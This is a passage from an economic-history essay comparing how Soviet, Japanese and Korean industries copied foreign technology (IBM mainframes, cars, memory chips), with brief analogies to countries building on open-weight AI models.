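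Matching by speed probably understates how far behind some of the newer models were, though. The ES-1035 looks only one year behind, but the first ones stored data in ferrite cores (tiny magnetic rings), which IBM had begun to replace with integrated circuits in 1971.

### Why following IBM was so slow

CIA analysts concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical information, published and confidential, had helped the Ryad designers more than studying IBM machines had. This makes sense because the designers weren't trying to reproduce IBM's hardware. Their machines behaved like IBM's but had different circuits, which Goodman calls an "effective functional duplication."

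Soviet circuits differed from IBM's, which caused trouble at the lowest level of software. In most System/360 models, small built-in programs called microprograms translated each instruction into steps that the circuits could carry out, with timing that suited IBM's components. Soviet engineers may have tried using IBM's microprograms directly in the ES-1020. The first machines failed, and the engineers had to write their own microprograms.

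One Ryad, the East German ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Western experts judged that across the programme, duplicating IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences in hardware kept causing minor faults, and young programmers found translating someone else's software dull. The CIA also noted that it is hard to learn from published material how to assemble and test a large software system. Soviet programmers produced working copies but made no significant improvements to them, partly because they didn't understand why IBM had structured its systems as it had. Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict this.

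Published information could also mislead. In the 1960s, Western engineering journals published enthusiastic articles about circuit boards with many layers of wiring. Soviet designers used twelve layers for the ES-1050, one of the larger Ryads. American designers typically used no more than four for comparable circuits, because boards with more layers had more manufacturing defects. The Soviet team may not have noticed that the Americans had lost their enthusiasm, since companies tend to publicise a promising technique more than their later decision to give it up. Some ES-1050s stood idle for long periods after installation.

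Compatibility then tied the programme to IBM's timetable. For example, Soviet or East German engineers could have given the first Ryads their own version of virtual memory, which lets a program use disc storage as if it were main memory. But a version that differed from IBM's would have left the machines unable to run IBM's operating system, so the engineers waited to see how IBM did it. IBM's System/370 appeared in 1970–71, the first Ryad-2 prototypes were ready in 1976, and Soviet Ryad-2 machines were still leaving the factory without virtual memory in late 1979. Each new IBM series started the process again. The CIA had foreseen this in 1973, when Ryad was barely in production and IBM had already moved on to System/370.

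IBM could also unintentionally make its computers harder to copy. By 1980 it was moving parts of its operating systems into confidential microprograms, which outsiders couldn't read. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to try to steal them.

Ryad computers were hard to use once they arrived. Soviet factories were usually judged mainly on how many processors they made, Goodman writes, and less on how many printers, disc drives and other attachments they made. Customers far away or in another ministry had little influence, so managers had no reason to spend money on installation and repair. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan ran its ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating and worked about three hours a day instead of the intended fifteen. Operators who knew little English needed dictionaries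 because the system's commands were still in English.

### Did copying ruin Soviet computing?

Malinovsky, a Ukrainian computer engineer who worked in the Soviet industry, thinks copying IBM's computers held back Soviet computing. He accepts that people learned something from the programme, particularly about peripheral equipment and adapting foreign systems. But he argues that the country gave up the position its scientists had won in the 1950s and 1960s, spent enormous sums for marginal benefits, and went on to copy American microprocessors. Rameev estimated that breakdowns and repairs of obsolete computers cost the Soviet Union about 500 million roubles in 1989 alone.

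Levin argues that there was no Soviet alternative. He says nobody in the country was going to make a serious attempt to write original system software of comparable scope, and applied programming couldn't develop without it. Copying IBM's software provided a high standard at once. He adds that the European companies fell further behind IBM in later years, so ICL would have been a poor choice. Levin led the original project, so he is not neutral. But the CIA, which had no reason to protect his reputation, also called the concept sound in 1973 and blamed the delays on component shortages, outdated production methods and poor coordination.

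The critics have a strong case about the 1950s. Malinovsky writes that Lebedev's first BESM was the fastest computer in Europe in the middle of that decade. By the 1960s the Soviet position was much weaker, especially outside scientific work. The first large commercial computer with transistors went on sale in the United States in 1958, but the Soviet military's main computer didn't get them until late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of that computer, counting both versions, over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 computers in its comparable 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman also thinks that Soviet engineers were already making functional equivalents of selected Western products, more slowly than Western companies had made the originals. The Ryad decision made this practice official and much more ambitious.

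Rameev's Ural series comes closest to testing the home-grown alternative. Soviet engineers designed it as a family of compatible computers, and production began in 1965, at about the same time as System/360's. The machines were hard to program and poorly suited to office work, and Goodman doubts that the factory made more than 1,000 across all three models. But the Urals never had anything like Ryad's budget, so the comparison isn't quite fair. With the same 300,000 people and the same orders for discs and circuits, a Soviet design might have reached customers as soon as Ryad did, or sooner.

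A Soviet-designed computer would have arrived with much less software. Critics and defenders of the copying probably disagree mainly about how much that mattered. If copying the operating system took as long as writing it had taken IBM, the critics can say the country might as well have written its own and learned more. The defenders can reply that a team which needed that long with IBM's system to copy would have needed far longer without it. The defenders' argument seems stronger, at least for the early 1970s, because few Soviet programmers had ever built a large system. But their case also depends on the applications that compatibility was meant to make available, and by 1979 the bloc had adapted fewer of them than planned. Many Ryad computers had too little memory, trained programmers were scarce, and much of the software didn't suit Soviet needs.

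After his institute lost the argument, Lebedev refused an invitation to join the Ryad project and carried on with supercomputers. The institute is now known mainly for its Elbrus line, which had two models by 1979, Elbrus-1 and Elbrus-2. Even Elbrus seems to have been less independent than its reputation, as Goodman thought the first model followed the American Burroughs B7700. Other lines turned towards American designs without any order to copy IBM. Yerevan's Nairi minicomputer was at first compatible with no other machine, but designers later rebuilt it along the lines of the American PDP-11. Ryad took up only a fraction of the country's known computer-making capacity, and much of the rest went into secret military systems that outsiders couldn't assess.

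The programme also made disc storage and printers that could handle Russian text generally available to Soviet users for the first time. Publishers printed 50,000 to 100,000 copies of books on Ryad, when 10,000 had been a large run for a programming text. Goodman concluded that the bloc had much more computing ability of its own than before, even though its planners still had to wait for the Americans' next move. American companies learned what to build from their customers. Soviet designers had few customers with any influence, and by following IBM they were in effect building what American users had asked for.

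Central planning explains much of this, but not the differences within the programme. East Germany also had a planned economy, yet its ES-1040 was the best-engineered of the first Ryads. The CIA rated its circuit boards close to Western standards. The ES-1020 followed IBM's design less closely, and a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on one failed. The East Germans had more experience with precision manufacturing and better access to Western technology, particularly through West Germany.

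In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND Corporation study, Gustafson (1981) compared computers with two other Soviet industries that had borrowed heavily from the West. The Soviet Union started with almost no experience of the newer chemical products and bought complete chemical factories for twenty years. By the end of the 1970s, Western equipment produced between two-thirds and all of the country's output of several plastics and fibres, and Soviet research in those fields was still weak, possibly weaker than it would have been without the imports. Truck-making, by contrast, was already a Soviet strength. When an American company designed foundries for a new truck plant on the Kama River, a rotating team of 70 Soviet engineers supervised the work in the United States, and Soviet managers kept control of installation. Gustafson inferred that the more skill an industry already has, the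 more it gains from foreign technology.

Computers fell somewhere between the two. Ryad was a serious attempt to build domestic skills, and Soviet factories learned to make the hardware in quantity. But Gustafson found that after fifteen years the gap hadn't closed and the industry apparently still couldn't advance independently. He considered internal obstacles, above all poor relations between the factories and the people who used their machines, more serious than Western export controls. The Soviet Union depended on the West most for software, the area where it had innovated least.

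His comparison makes ICL's offer look better than it did to Kalmykov. Soviet hardware designers were fairly skilled, but Soviet programmers lacked the practical knowledge of building and testing large systems, which manuals didn't teach and ICL was offering to share. The Kama River project suggests Soviet engineers could make good use of that kind of contact. Japanese manufacturers also followed IBM's architecture, with much better results, so choosing IBM's design can't have been enough to make the Soviet programme fail. Still, Levin may have been right that ICL was a declining partner, and its offer would not have given a factory manager in Minsk a reason to repair a computer in Uzbekistan.

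## Why did Japanese firms gain from copying the same machines?

Hitachi decided in June 1964, two months after IBM announced System/360, that its next computers should run IBM's programs. The Soviet government made the same decision three and a half years later. By the mid-1970s Fujitsu, another Japanese company, was building a mainframe (a large general-purpose computer) that it considered the fastest in the world, while Soviet factories had just started making a model comparable to one that IBM first built in 1965. Both countries copied the same architecture, but Japanese firms could buy American patents and know-how, they already made good electronic parts, and many of their customers could choose IBM instead.

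### Buying the right to copy

Japanese makers started with some of the same weaknesses as the Soviet ones. Aoki (2018) explains in *Sperry Rand's Progress in the Japanese Computer Market and Negotiations with Toshiba* that the Japanese firms had grown out of the electronics and telecommunications industries, whereas IBM had grown out of office machines. They lacked software and good peripheral equipment, such as printers and disc drives, and they needed IBM's basic patents.

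IBM also needed the Japanese government's help, because Japan's foreign exchange law stopped its Japanese subsidiary from sending patent fees to the parent company. The subsidiary had been trying to get around this since 1956, but the government would not approve its plan unconditionally while IBM refused to license its patents to Japanese firms. The trade ministry, MITI, negotiated a settlement in 1960. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020), IBM licensed its present and future patents for five years, for royalties of 5% on machines and 1% on components. IBM also agreed to wait two years before making computers in Japan, which delayed local production of its popular 1401 until 1963, according to Shimamoto's *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (2021).

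A patent licence permits a company to use an invention but doesn't include the technical knowledge to do so. Hitachi and other makers also asked IBM for technical help, and IBM refused, so most of them turned to IBM's American competitors. Hitachi signed with RCA in 1961, and NEC worked with Honeywell. Fujitsu relied on its own technology and on research that MITI sponsored.

MITI meanwhile kept out as many 1401s as it could and steered government offices and national universities towards Japanese machines. In the 1960s about a quarter of domestically made computers were in government offices, according to Marie Anchordoguy's *Mastering the market* (1988). Other customers were harder to win, because IBM rented out its computers and could afford to wait years for its money. In 1961 MITI and seven manufacturers set up a rental company, JECC, which bought the manufacturers' machines and leased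 them to users. The monthly rent was 1/44 of the sale price, so it took almost four years to cover the price of a machine.

JECC gave the makers cash early, but it didn't protect them from the consequences of making bad computers. When a customer returned a machine at the end of the contract, the maker had to buy it back at its remaining book value. A Soviet factory manager who had met the year's target for processors had no comparable reason to care what happened to them afterwards.

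### How Hitachi and Fujitsu came to choose IBM's design

Shigeru Takahashi, an engineer who helped start Hitachi's IBM-compatible business, draws on memory and press reports in *プラグコンパティブル・メインフレームの盛衰（1）* ("The Rise and Fall of Plug-Compatible Mainframes") (2003). He recalls that Hitachi's first RCA-designed machine sold well at first, while MITI was holding back imports, and then quickly lost ground. When System/360 appeared, Hitachi encouraged RCA to make its next series compatible with it.

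RCA announced the series in December 1964, with an improvement that let the computer switch between programs quickly. Each program had its own set of registers, the small, fast stores that a processor works from, though the computer was limited to four programs at a time. Ordinary programs written for IBM's machines would still run, but IBM's operating system would not. Watts Humphrey, who managed software development at IBM, said later that IBM had most feared a fully compatible RCA machine. IBM gave its software away with its hardware, so it couldn't have charged RCA's customers for using it.

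Hitachi based its 1965 series on RCA's design anyway. But RCA kept falling behind with its larger models, and from about 1969 Hitachi developed its own while still paying royalties. By January 1971 RCA was sending engineers to a Hitachi factory because it was considering importing one of Hitachi's machines. RCA left the computer business that September, after losing about $490 million. Hitachi paid $3.4 million to end the contract, and Takahashi thinks Hitachi was better off without RCA.

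RCA's withdrawal also matters to the Soviet argument about ICL, whose machines descended from the same RCA design. If the Soviet programme had chosen ICL in 1969, it would have tied itself to a family of machines that RCA abandoned within two years. Losing RCA did Hitachi little harm because its engineers were already designing their own models.

Fujitsu's leading computer designer, Toshio Ikeda, wanted compatibility for a different reason. He believed the computer business could grow only by exporting, and that foreign customers would insist on running their IBM programs. The government's plans pushed the two companies together. In 1971, under American pressure, Japan promised to open its computer market, and MITI offered the makers subsidies to prepare. The finance ministry thought six recipients were too many, so MITI asked the companies to form groups.

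On 21 October 1971 Hitachi and Fujitsu agreed to develop a common series, the M series, on the architecture of IBM's System/370. Each took two of the four models, and they continued to compete for customers. NEC and Toshiba formed a second group, which developed the ACOS series, and Mitsubishi and Oki formed a third, which developed the COSMO series. Neither series followed IBM's architecture. The subsidy for all three groups came to about 57 billion yen in 1972–76, according to Takahashi and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers*, though Shimamoto gives that figure for each group. The total was roughly $190 million at the exchange rates of the time, and the firms also spent their own money.

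### An American partner that needed money

Gene Amdahl, one of the architects of System/360, left IBM and founded his own company in 1970 to build faster machines that would run IBM's software. Fujitsu invested $5 million, made Ikeda an adviser and set up a laboratory on Amdahl's premises. Hitachi also considered investing but couldn't agree on terms. Hitachi's representative reported in 1972 that there was much to learn technically, but that Amdahl's company was naive about money and would be in trouble if development ran late.

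Development ran late. In August 1972 IBM announced the 370/168, which had virtual memory, and Amdahl had to redesign its machine to match. The chips were difficult to make, and by January 1974 the company was nearly out of cash. Fujitsu gave it an emergency loan, with an agreement that Fujitsu would do all the manufacturing. Some people at Fujitsu wanted to abandon the project, but Ikeda's superiors backed him, and the Amdahl 470V/6 was finished in October 1974. Over the next two years Amdahl shipped nearly half as many machines as IBM in the same class.

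Fujitsu's flagship M-series computer, the M-190, was the same machine as Amdahl's. Fujitsu's *FACOM M-190 (1974)* says it had two to three times the processing capacity of the 370/168, then IBM's largest model. Fujitsu is describing its own product, but Amdahl's sales suggest that buyers were impressed. The engineers needed 26 months after IBM's announcement to produce a competitor with virtual memory. New Ryad-2 machines still lacked it in late 1979.

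The M series also shows how much Fujitsu gained from copying. Its staff worked with Amdahl, who knew why System/360 was designed as it was, while Soviet programmers had to guess the reasons from IBM's manuals. The agreement also gave Fujitsu the manufacturing, which it might not have received if Amdahl had had more money, and so it learned to produce some of the most advanced computer hardware of the 1970s.

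### Rivals, customers and chips

Foreign sales gave the Japanese makers demanding customers. Massachusetts Mutual, an American insurer and longtime IBM customer, paid $5.5 million for an Amdahl machine that Fujitsu had built, $1.3 million less than the price of IBM's equivalent, according to Time's *COMPUTERS*. Such a customer could go back to IBM if the machine broke down too often. Soviet designers had no contact with customers like this and hardly any with their own users.

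In Japan, domestic makers had outsold foreign ones since 1968, in both total value and machines installed, according to Shimamoto. Foreign companies may have remained stronger in large computers. *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989), a polemical book that a congressman read into the record, put IBM's share of large business machines in Japan near 75% for most of the 1960s. Japan finished opening its market on 1 April 1976, and the surge of foreign computers that some observers had feared didn't come. Protection had lasted long enough for the M series to be ready, and the makers had known it would end.

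MITI originally wanted a single state-backed company to make all of Japan's computers, but the makers refused. The ministry got its way in aircraft. Shimamoto describes how a mostly state-owned company designed and sold a passenger plane, the YS-11, while six manufacturers built the parts and charged their costs plus a profit. The manufacturers could not lose money, so they had little reason to cut costs or find out what airlines wanted. By 1970 the company had lost more than its entire capital, and the manufacturers later became suppliers to Boeing. The YS-11 lost money even though it was a Japanese design, which is evidence against blaming Soviet computing's problems on a lack of originality.

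The Japanese firms were also strong in components, and MITI tried to build on that strength. The VLSI project (1976–1980) brought together five competing computer makers to work on very large-scale integration, which puts many thousands of components on one chip. In 1976 Saito, a MITI official, described the project's subsidy as a response to "FS", or Future System, the generation of computers IBM was thought to be planning. His article, *FS対抗次世代電子計算機用超LSI開発促進費補助金について*, gives the long-standing aim of Japanese policy as a domestic share of at least 50%.

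Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science (2002) credits this work with helping the makers build powerful computers and export many to the West in the late 1980s. But Fujitsu finished the M-190 in November 1975, before the project began. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History* calls it the first mainframe made entirely with large-scale integrated circuits. So the project helped firms that were already good at chips. The Soviet Union's chip factories couldn't supply the first Ryads, and a joint laboratory wouldn't have changed that.

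By 1990 the Japanese makers were ahead of IBM on some measures. Time reported that Fujitsu had announced a machine that could carry out up to 600 million instructions a second, against an estimated 210 million for IBM's new generation, though the magazine thought IBM had the better reputation for reliability. That year Fujitsu also bought ICL, the company whose help Moscow had turned down.

### The price of following IBM

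A compatible computer is useful only while it runs the leader's latest software. In October 1981 IBM announced MVS/XA, a new operating system for its largest machines. Mitsubishi was about to enter the market for compatible machines, where Hitachi already competed. Analysts thought the two firms would need six months to a year to adjust their designs, and that IBM would have no competition in the meantime. Some Hitachi and Mitsubishi employees then sought confidential IBM documents.

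The FBI set up a fake consulting firm in Silicon Valley to catch Japanese companies buying IBM's secrets, and IBM supplied real ones as bait. Time's *Now, from the FBI* describes a Hitachi engineer photographing a new IBM storage unit at five in the morning, in an aircraft-engine factory whose managers knew about the trap. On 22 June 1982 agents arrested six Japanese businessmen, and prosecutors obtained warrants for twelve other people. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations*, Hitachi had paid $622,000 for information and Mitsubishi $26,000. A public relations adviser to Japanese companies told the newspaper that the companies seemed to want compatibility rather than technology, but the documents they asked for also covered how IBM connected its circuits. Hitachi later pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport stolen secrets and paid a $10,000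 fine. Mitsubishi maintained its plea of not guilty.

IBM didn't register copyright in its operating systems until 1978, two years after Fujitsu shipped its first operating system for the M series. *The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes* (Stork, 1987) therefore treats IBM's earlier software as free for anyone to use. In October 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of copying it illegally. Fujitsu replied that it had written its own system and borrowed only public-domain material. In 1983 Fujitsu agreed to pay for past and future use, but the agreement was vague about which information Fujitsu could have, and in 1985 IBM took the matter to arbitration.

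IBM was also withholding more of its source code, the form of a program that people can read. In 1987 the arbitrators decided that selected Fujitsu employees who did no other software development could read IBM's source code in a guarded room and write down only the details that a compatible system needed. Fujitsu's programmers could use these notes freely once independent staff had checked them. Fujitsu's payments came to about $833 million, of which $237 million was still due when the arbitrators announced the sum in 1988, plus up to $51 million a year for access until 1997. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, considered Fujitsu the clear winner, while analysts who spoke to Time disagreed about who had won.

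The $833 million was more than the government had given all six makers to develop their new series, even after adjusting for inflation. Fujitsu was large enough to pay it. A smaller follower might have had to leave the market, and IBM would have had one fewer competitor.

### Was it lock-in?

Mainframes declined in the 1990s, as small computers became powerful enough to do their work. Sales of the largest ones in Japan fell from 1,220 in 1996 to 217 in 2003, according to *ビジネスコンピュータの変移*, a Japanese study of business computers. Fujitsu and Hitachi had built much of their success on mainframes, and Japan's software industry never became internationally competitive except in games. Copying was not necessarily to blame for these problems.

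Designing its own machines didn't protect NEC or make it better than other Japanese firms at selling software abroad. NEC hadn't adopted IBM's mainframe architecture, and its own PC-9800 series dominated the Japanese personal computer market for years. In the 1980s NEC had 51.3% of that market, and 5,000 software packages were available for its machines. Its dominance ended in the mid-1990s, when cheap IBM-compatible PCs arrived. NEC may have lost the market partly because its machines weren't compatible.

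Another reason is that Fujitsu and Hitachi copied IBM's architecture but chose their own circuits. In the 1990s Hitachi did well for a few years with fast bipolar chips, while IBM kept improving a cheaper type called CMOS, which had caught up by 1999. Hardware prices were falling, and selling compatible machines on their own became unprofitable. After 2000 Hitachi bought CMOS chips from IBM, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Hitachi's bet on the more expensive circuits looks like an ordinary misjudgement, since IBM's architecture hadn't forced it.

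The case for lock-in is much stronger for operating systems. By 1982 Fujitsu's customers depended on its IBM-compatible software, so Fujitsu couldn't drop compatibility without abandoning them, and it paid IBM hundreds of millions of dollars to remain compatible. Its programmers also had less time for new work because they had to reproduce IBM's decisions. It is hard to say how much this hurt Japanese software in general, because the firms that didn't copy IBM had trouble too.

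### What the comparison can prove

By the late 1980s, Takahashi writes, every IBM-compatible mainframe on the market was originally a Hitachi or Fujitsu product, so copying IBM's architecture was not enough by itself to ruin an industry. The Japanese case also helps answer whether a country gets worse at innovating while it imitates, which the growth model left open. Japanese engineers got better at what they had to work out for themselves, such as circuits and manufacturing. They made less progress in software, where they were following IBM closely. The Soviet programme had the same pattern.

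The comparison can't show which of Japan's advantages mattered most, because Japan had nearly all of them at once. Anchordoguy, in *Computers, Inc.* (1989), emphasises government help, particularly the rental company. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Competing Economies* (1991), for which Anchordoguy was a contractor, concluded that successful Asian governments had supported their industries while making them compete with the best foreign firms. That conclusion fits computers and the YS-11 quite well. But the Soviet Union couldn't have reproduced this combination by changing one policy, because American export controls ruled out a partnership like Fujitsu's with Amdahl, and a planned economy had no rival sellers for a ministry to encourage.

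Both countries' experience is also only a limited guide to AI models. Hitachi and the Minsk factory copied a description of how a computer should behave, then had to design and manufacture one that behaved that way. The nearest equivalent in AI is a lab that borrows a published architecture and pretrains its own weights. A ministry that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it skips most of the work from which Japanese engineers learned.

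## How did Korean firms move from copying to their own designs?

Korean manufacturers started far behind Japanese ones. In the 1960s, when Hitachi and Fujitsu were designing computers, Korean firms were assembling radios and cars from imported parts. By the early 1990s Hyundai could design a whole car, engine included, and Samsung made more one-megabit memory chips than any other company. Both had begun with designs bought from foreign competitors. Daewoo, which built cars in a joint venture with General Motors, had begun the same way but still couldn't design an engine in 1995.

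### From kits to designs

Linsu Kim, a management scholar at Korea University, gave the best-known account of this change in the 1997 book *Imitation to Innovation*. Kim (2003), in *Technology Transfer & Intellectual Property Rights*, describes a series of stages that ends in innovation. At first a firm buys everything, including the parts, the assembly instructions and often the help of foreign staff, and uses cheap labour to make a standard product. Local rivals soon do the same, so each firm has to understand the technology well enough to make its own version. Kim calls this duplicative imitation, meaning knock-offs and clones, and thinks it describes most Korean industry in the 1960s and 1970s. Korean wages then rose, and countries such as Thailand and Malaysia could make the same goods more cheaply. In the 1980s Korean firms turned to creative imitation, which takes a lot of research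 and produces similar products with new features.

Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) also explains Korean growth as learning from borrowed technology, but puts more emphasis on the state. *Learning to Be Lean in an Emerging Economy* (Amsden and Kang, 1995) describes the same progression in carmaking, from assembling imported kits to mass-producing a single model and then exporting a wide range.

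The steelmaker POSCO moved from copying to its own designs by building the same kind of plant several times. Japanese suppliers took full charge of the first phase, which had a capacity of a million tons a year. Three expansions raised that to 8.5 million tons by 1981, and Korean engineers directed more of the work each time. The cost of foreign engineering fell from $6.13 to $0.30 per ton.

Much of the early learning was cheap. Korean firms took apart the machines they had imported, read catalogues and trade journals, and paid foreign engineers to moonlight for them. Wonil, a small repair shop, built its first rolling mill after watching another firm use an imported one. Korea barely enforced patents, and foreign owners rarely objected because the technology no longer gave them much of an advantage. By the 1980s Korean firms had to pay for the technology they wanted, because its owners still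 relied on it for their profits. Their royalty payments rose from $16.3 million in 1967–71 to $1.18 billion in 1982–86. Korea's research spending rose from 0.32% of GDP in 1971 to 2.68% in 2000.

Kim's stages are only partly encouraging for a country that builds on open weights. Korean firms got through the first stage by copying for free, but had to spend money on licences, salaries and research to get through the second. Nobody gave them technology as close to the frontier as today's best open models, which are four months behind it. A follower in AI can copy much more before it has to pay, so it might put off its own research for longer.

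### Hyundai builds an engine

Hyundai Motor was founded in 1967 and a year later began making cars from kits supplied by Ford of Europe. Its own first model, the Pony, followed in the mid-1970s. Kim puts the Pony's Korean content at 90%, but Hyundai made the engine and gearbox under licence from Mitsubishi, as its engineers explain in *The Design and Development of the Hyundai Alpha Engine* (1989). Hyundai's share of the Korean passenger-car market rose from 19.2% in 1970 to 73.9% in 1979.

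Amsden and Kang split the development of a new car into six jobs: styling, engine design, prototypes, final drawings, preparation for production, and pilot production. For its 1976–84 models, Hyundai bought all or part of almost every job from outsiders. Between 1985 and 1990 it made the most progress on prototypes, preparation for production, and pilot production, the jobs closest to ordinary factory work. Hyundai reported that from 1991 it could do all six without outside help.

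The Alpha engine was ready that year, and Hyundai calls it the first engine created in Korea. Its designer described five years of "countless setbacks and failures" to Torque, a Singaporean car magazine, and called the result revenge against Mitsubishi. Hyundai had a good Mitsubishi engine throughout those years. A manager who compared the two in the third year would surely have cancelled the Korean one, for the same reason that a minister today would choose to fine-tune a rival's model. Hyundai avoided that choice by continuing to sell cars with licensed engines while a separate team learned to design one.

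Kim (1998), in *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning*, argues that Hyundai's managers deliberately created crises inside the company to make people learn faster. This fits Kim's view that effort matters more than existing knowledge in the long run, because knowledge goes out of date.

Even so, Hyundai in 1995 was very good at combining other people's ideas. Amsden and Kang thought it could pick the best components from many foreign sources and fit them into its own car, but could not yet invent a new kind of brake or transmission.

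### Daewoo's partner

General Motors had a Korean joint venture before Daewoo was involved. According to The Truth About Cars' *Abandoned History*, the venture sold lightly rebadged versions of GM's European and Australian models, which didn't suit Korean buyers. Daewoo inherited the arrangement. GM controlled product development, and most models came from Opel, its German subsidiary.

In Kim's comparison of the two carmakers, Daewoo spent 19% as much as Hyundai on improving its products and processes between 1976 and 1981, although its factories had about 70% of Hyundai's capacity. In 1982 Daewoo used 19.5% of its capacity and Hyundai used 67.3%. Daewoo made 2.61 cars per worker and Hyundai made 8.55.

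These figures exaggerate the effect of GM's control. A factory that stands idle most of the year will have low output per worker however well its engineers understand cars, and a company with few sales has little to spend on improvements. The venture's Korean partner had also been failing, and a state bank had replaced it. The period after Daewoo took over management from GM in 1983 is better evidence, because the same company was now under different control. Daewoo set up a proper research department and adopted Japanese methods of managing stock, and Kim reports marked improvements within a year. The partners kept quarrelling until they separated in 1992, and Daewoo then recovered second place in the market.

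The lost years were hard to make up, though. Amsden and Kang found that Daewoo spent relatively little on its own research and was trying to catch up by buying a British design firm, Hawtal Whiting.

### Samsung catches up in memory chips

Samsung entered semiconductors in 1974 by buying Korea Semiconductor. In the early 1980s it decided to concentrate on DRAM, the chips used as a computer's working memory. Makers name each generation of DRAM for the number of bits a chip stores, so a 64K chip stores about 64,000. Each generation usually stores four times as many bits as the last.

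Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, didn't want to spend time on basic research while the Americans and Japanese pulled further ahead. He bought designs for the 64K and 256K chips from the American start-up Micron, and a manufacturing process and know-how for making 16K chips from Sharp of Japan, according to the Japanese trade magazine SEAJ Journal (2014). Samsung then built a factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* says that the 64K chip of 1983 cut Samsung's lag behind the leaders from ten years to four.

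Samsung quickly followed with a 256K chip in October 1984, about three years behind the leaders according to FAB, an online history of the industry. Micron dates its first 64K chip to 1981 and its 256K chip to 1984, so Samsung went from two years behind its supplier to roughly level with it in a single generation. Corporate histories need some care here, since Samsung (2012) calls its 256K chip the industry's first but then names Intel, Fujitsu and NEC as producers. Still, the chip passed IBM's quality tests in 1985, and IBM had no reason to favor Samsung.

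Tech Monitor reported that by the early 1990s Samsung was making 7 to 8 million one-megabit chips a month, more than anyone else, and was third in four-megabit chips, behind Toshiba and Hitachi. It planned to send out samples of a 64-megabit chip in 1994 and believed its Japanese rivals weren't as far along. In about a decade, Samsung had gone from four years behind to being among the leaders. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan records that Samsung leapt forward in the slump after 1995 while the Japanese makers declined.

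The Micron licence covered only two generations. If Samsung had relied on licences, it would have had to buy a new one every few years from companies it was starting to beat. Korea's state electronics institute, now called ETRI, ran joint research on 4, 16 and 64-megabit chips with firms and universities from 1986, which it describes in *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower*. Korean chip makers believed they couldn't enter the world market without their own technology, according to 주 (2019), a history in a Korean semiconductor journal.

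According to the same history, Samsung had invested 247.5 billion won in its two chip plants by the end of 1984, more than its Korean rivals Hyundai Electronics and Goldstar combined. Chip prices were collapsing at the time. A stand-alone company might well have given up, but Samsung's other businesses could cover the losses.

### What the contracts allowed

Hyundai and Samsung could both choose among suppliers. Hyundai licensed technology from several firms and had to make the pieces work together, which Kim considers the main reason it learned so fast. Hyundai also bore the loss if the car failed, whereas a joint-venture partner tends to be more passive because the supplier guarantees that the technology will work. Samsung's suppliers between 1983 and 1985 included American, German and Japanese companies, so no single supplier could decide what Samsung made next.

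Exports also mattered. Hyundai sold 62,592 cars in Europe, the Middle East and Asia between 1976 and 1980, nearly all of them Ponies. In 1983–86 it accounted for 97% of Korea's passenger-car exports, so Daewoo must have exported very few. Kim says only that "GM's global objectives" constrained Daewoo, but GM presumably saw little point in a Korean factory that competed with Opel. Amsden and Kang found that by the 1990s Korean carmakers had learned from this. They would sign almost any technical agreement, but none of the three largest would give up ownership and control in exchange.

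Open weights come with better terms than Daewoo had. Users can usually modify the model, sell what they build and switch to another developer's model when they like. But they get much less help than Korean firms did, as no developer of open weights promises to teach a ministry's engineers how to pretrain a model. Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, examined 1,634 contracts that Korean firms signed with foreign ones between 1970 and 1982. In 95% of them the seller agreed to hand over blueprints or provide training, and the other 5% were simple licences. Sellers had to ensure that the Korean firm could produce a particular product, at a stated quality, by a certain date. Their engineers trained Korean workers to design processes, build production lines and run the machines.

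### The government's part

For years the Korean government kept foreign cars out and gave domestic carmakers cheap credit. Elsewhere these policies have produced many bad cars. Amsden and Kang think Korea avoided that result because the government expected something in return, mainly exports. Exports are a good test of a subsidised company because its government's plans don't influence foreign customers. By 1993 the industry was exporting 38% of its passenger cars. The finance ministry also let companies charge more than the world price for a new model but discouraged them from raising the price later, so they could recover their investment but had to cut costs to make a profit.

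It is less clear that the state let failing firms close. Shinjin, GM's first Korean partner, had to sell its car business to the state-owned Korea Development Bank in November 1976, according to The Truth About Cars. GM had asked the government for a new partner. Shinjin's owners lost the business, but it kept running with public money.

State research institutes helped firms bargain as well as invent. Foreign companies refused to license colour television technology to Korea because they feared Korean competition in the American market, so three manufacturers hired the Korea Institute of Science and Technology to work on it with them. What they learned helped them get RCA's patents in 1974 at a much lower royalty. The institute also found its own way to make polyester film after a Japanese firm refused to share the process, and the Japanese firm promptly offered a deal. When the American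 company Corning Glass refused to share its optical fibre technology, a Korean research project took seven years to produce a working cable and then gradually came to an end. But it gave four Korean firms an alternative, which helped them get foreign licences on good terms in 1984.

The government also brought scientists home. As of 1967, almost 97% of the Korean scientists who had studied abroad had stayed there, compared with 35% for all countries. In the 1970s the government offered them generous packages to return, and few who returned left again. Private firms began doing the same in the 1980s. By 1995 Korean-Americans with long experience in the United States typically ran the carmakers' research centres. They brought know-how gained by practice, which no licence contained.

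Historians disagree about how much credit the government deserves. Zafar Mahmood, reviewing Kim's 1997 book, took its main conclusion to be that private industry achieved the country's ambitious goals, however helpful public policy was.

### Paying firms to copy, then to invent

Choi and Shim offer the most detailed evidence on the policy itself. In 1966 Korea began to exempt companies from tax on the fees they paid for foreign technology. It added a 10% tax credit for research in 1982 and raised it to 25% by 2009, but kept subsidising purchases of foreign technology until 2010. Korea therefore subsidised both copying and inventing for 28 years and changed the proportions, though people often describe it as having switched from one to the other.

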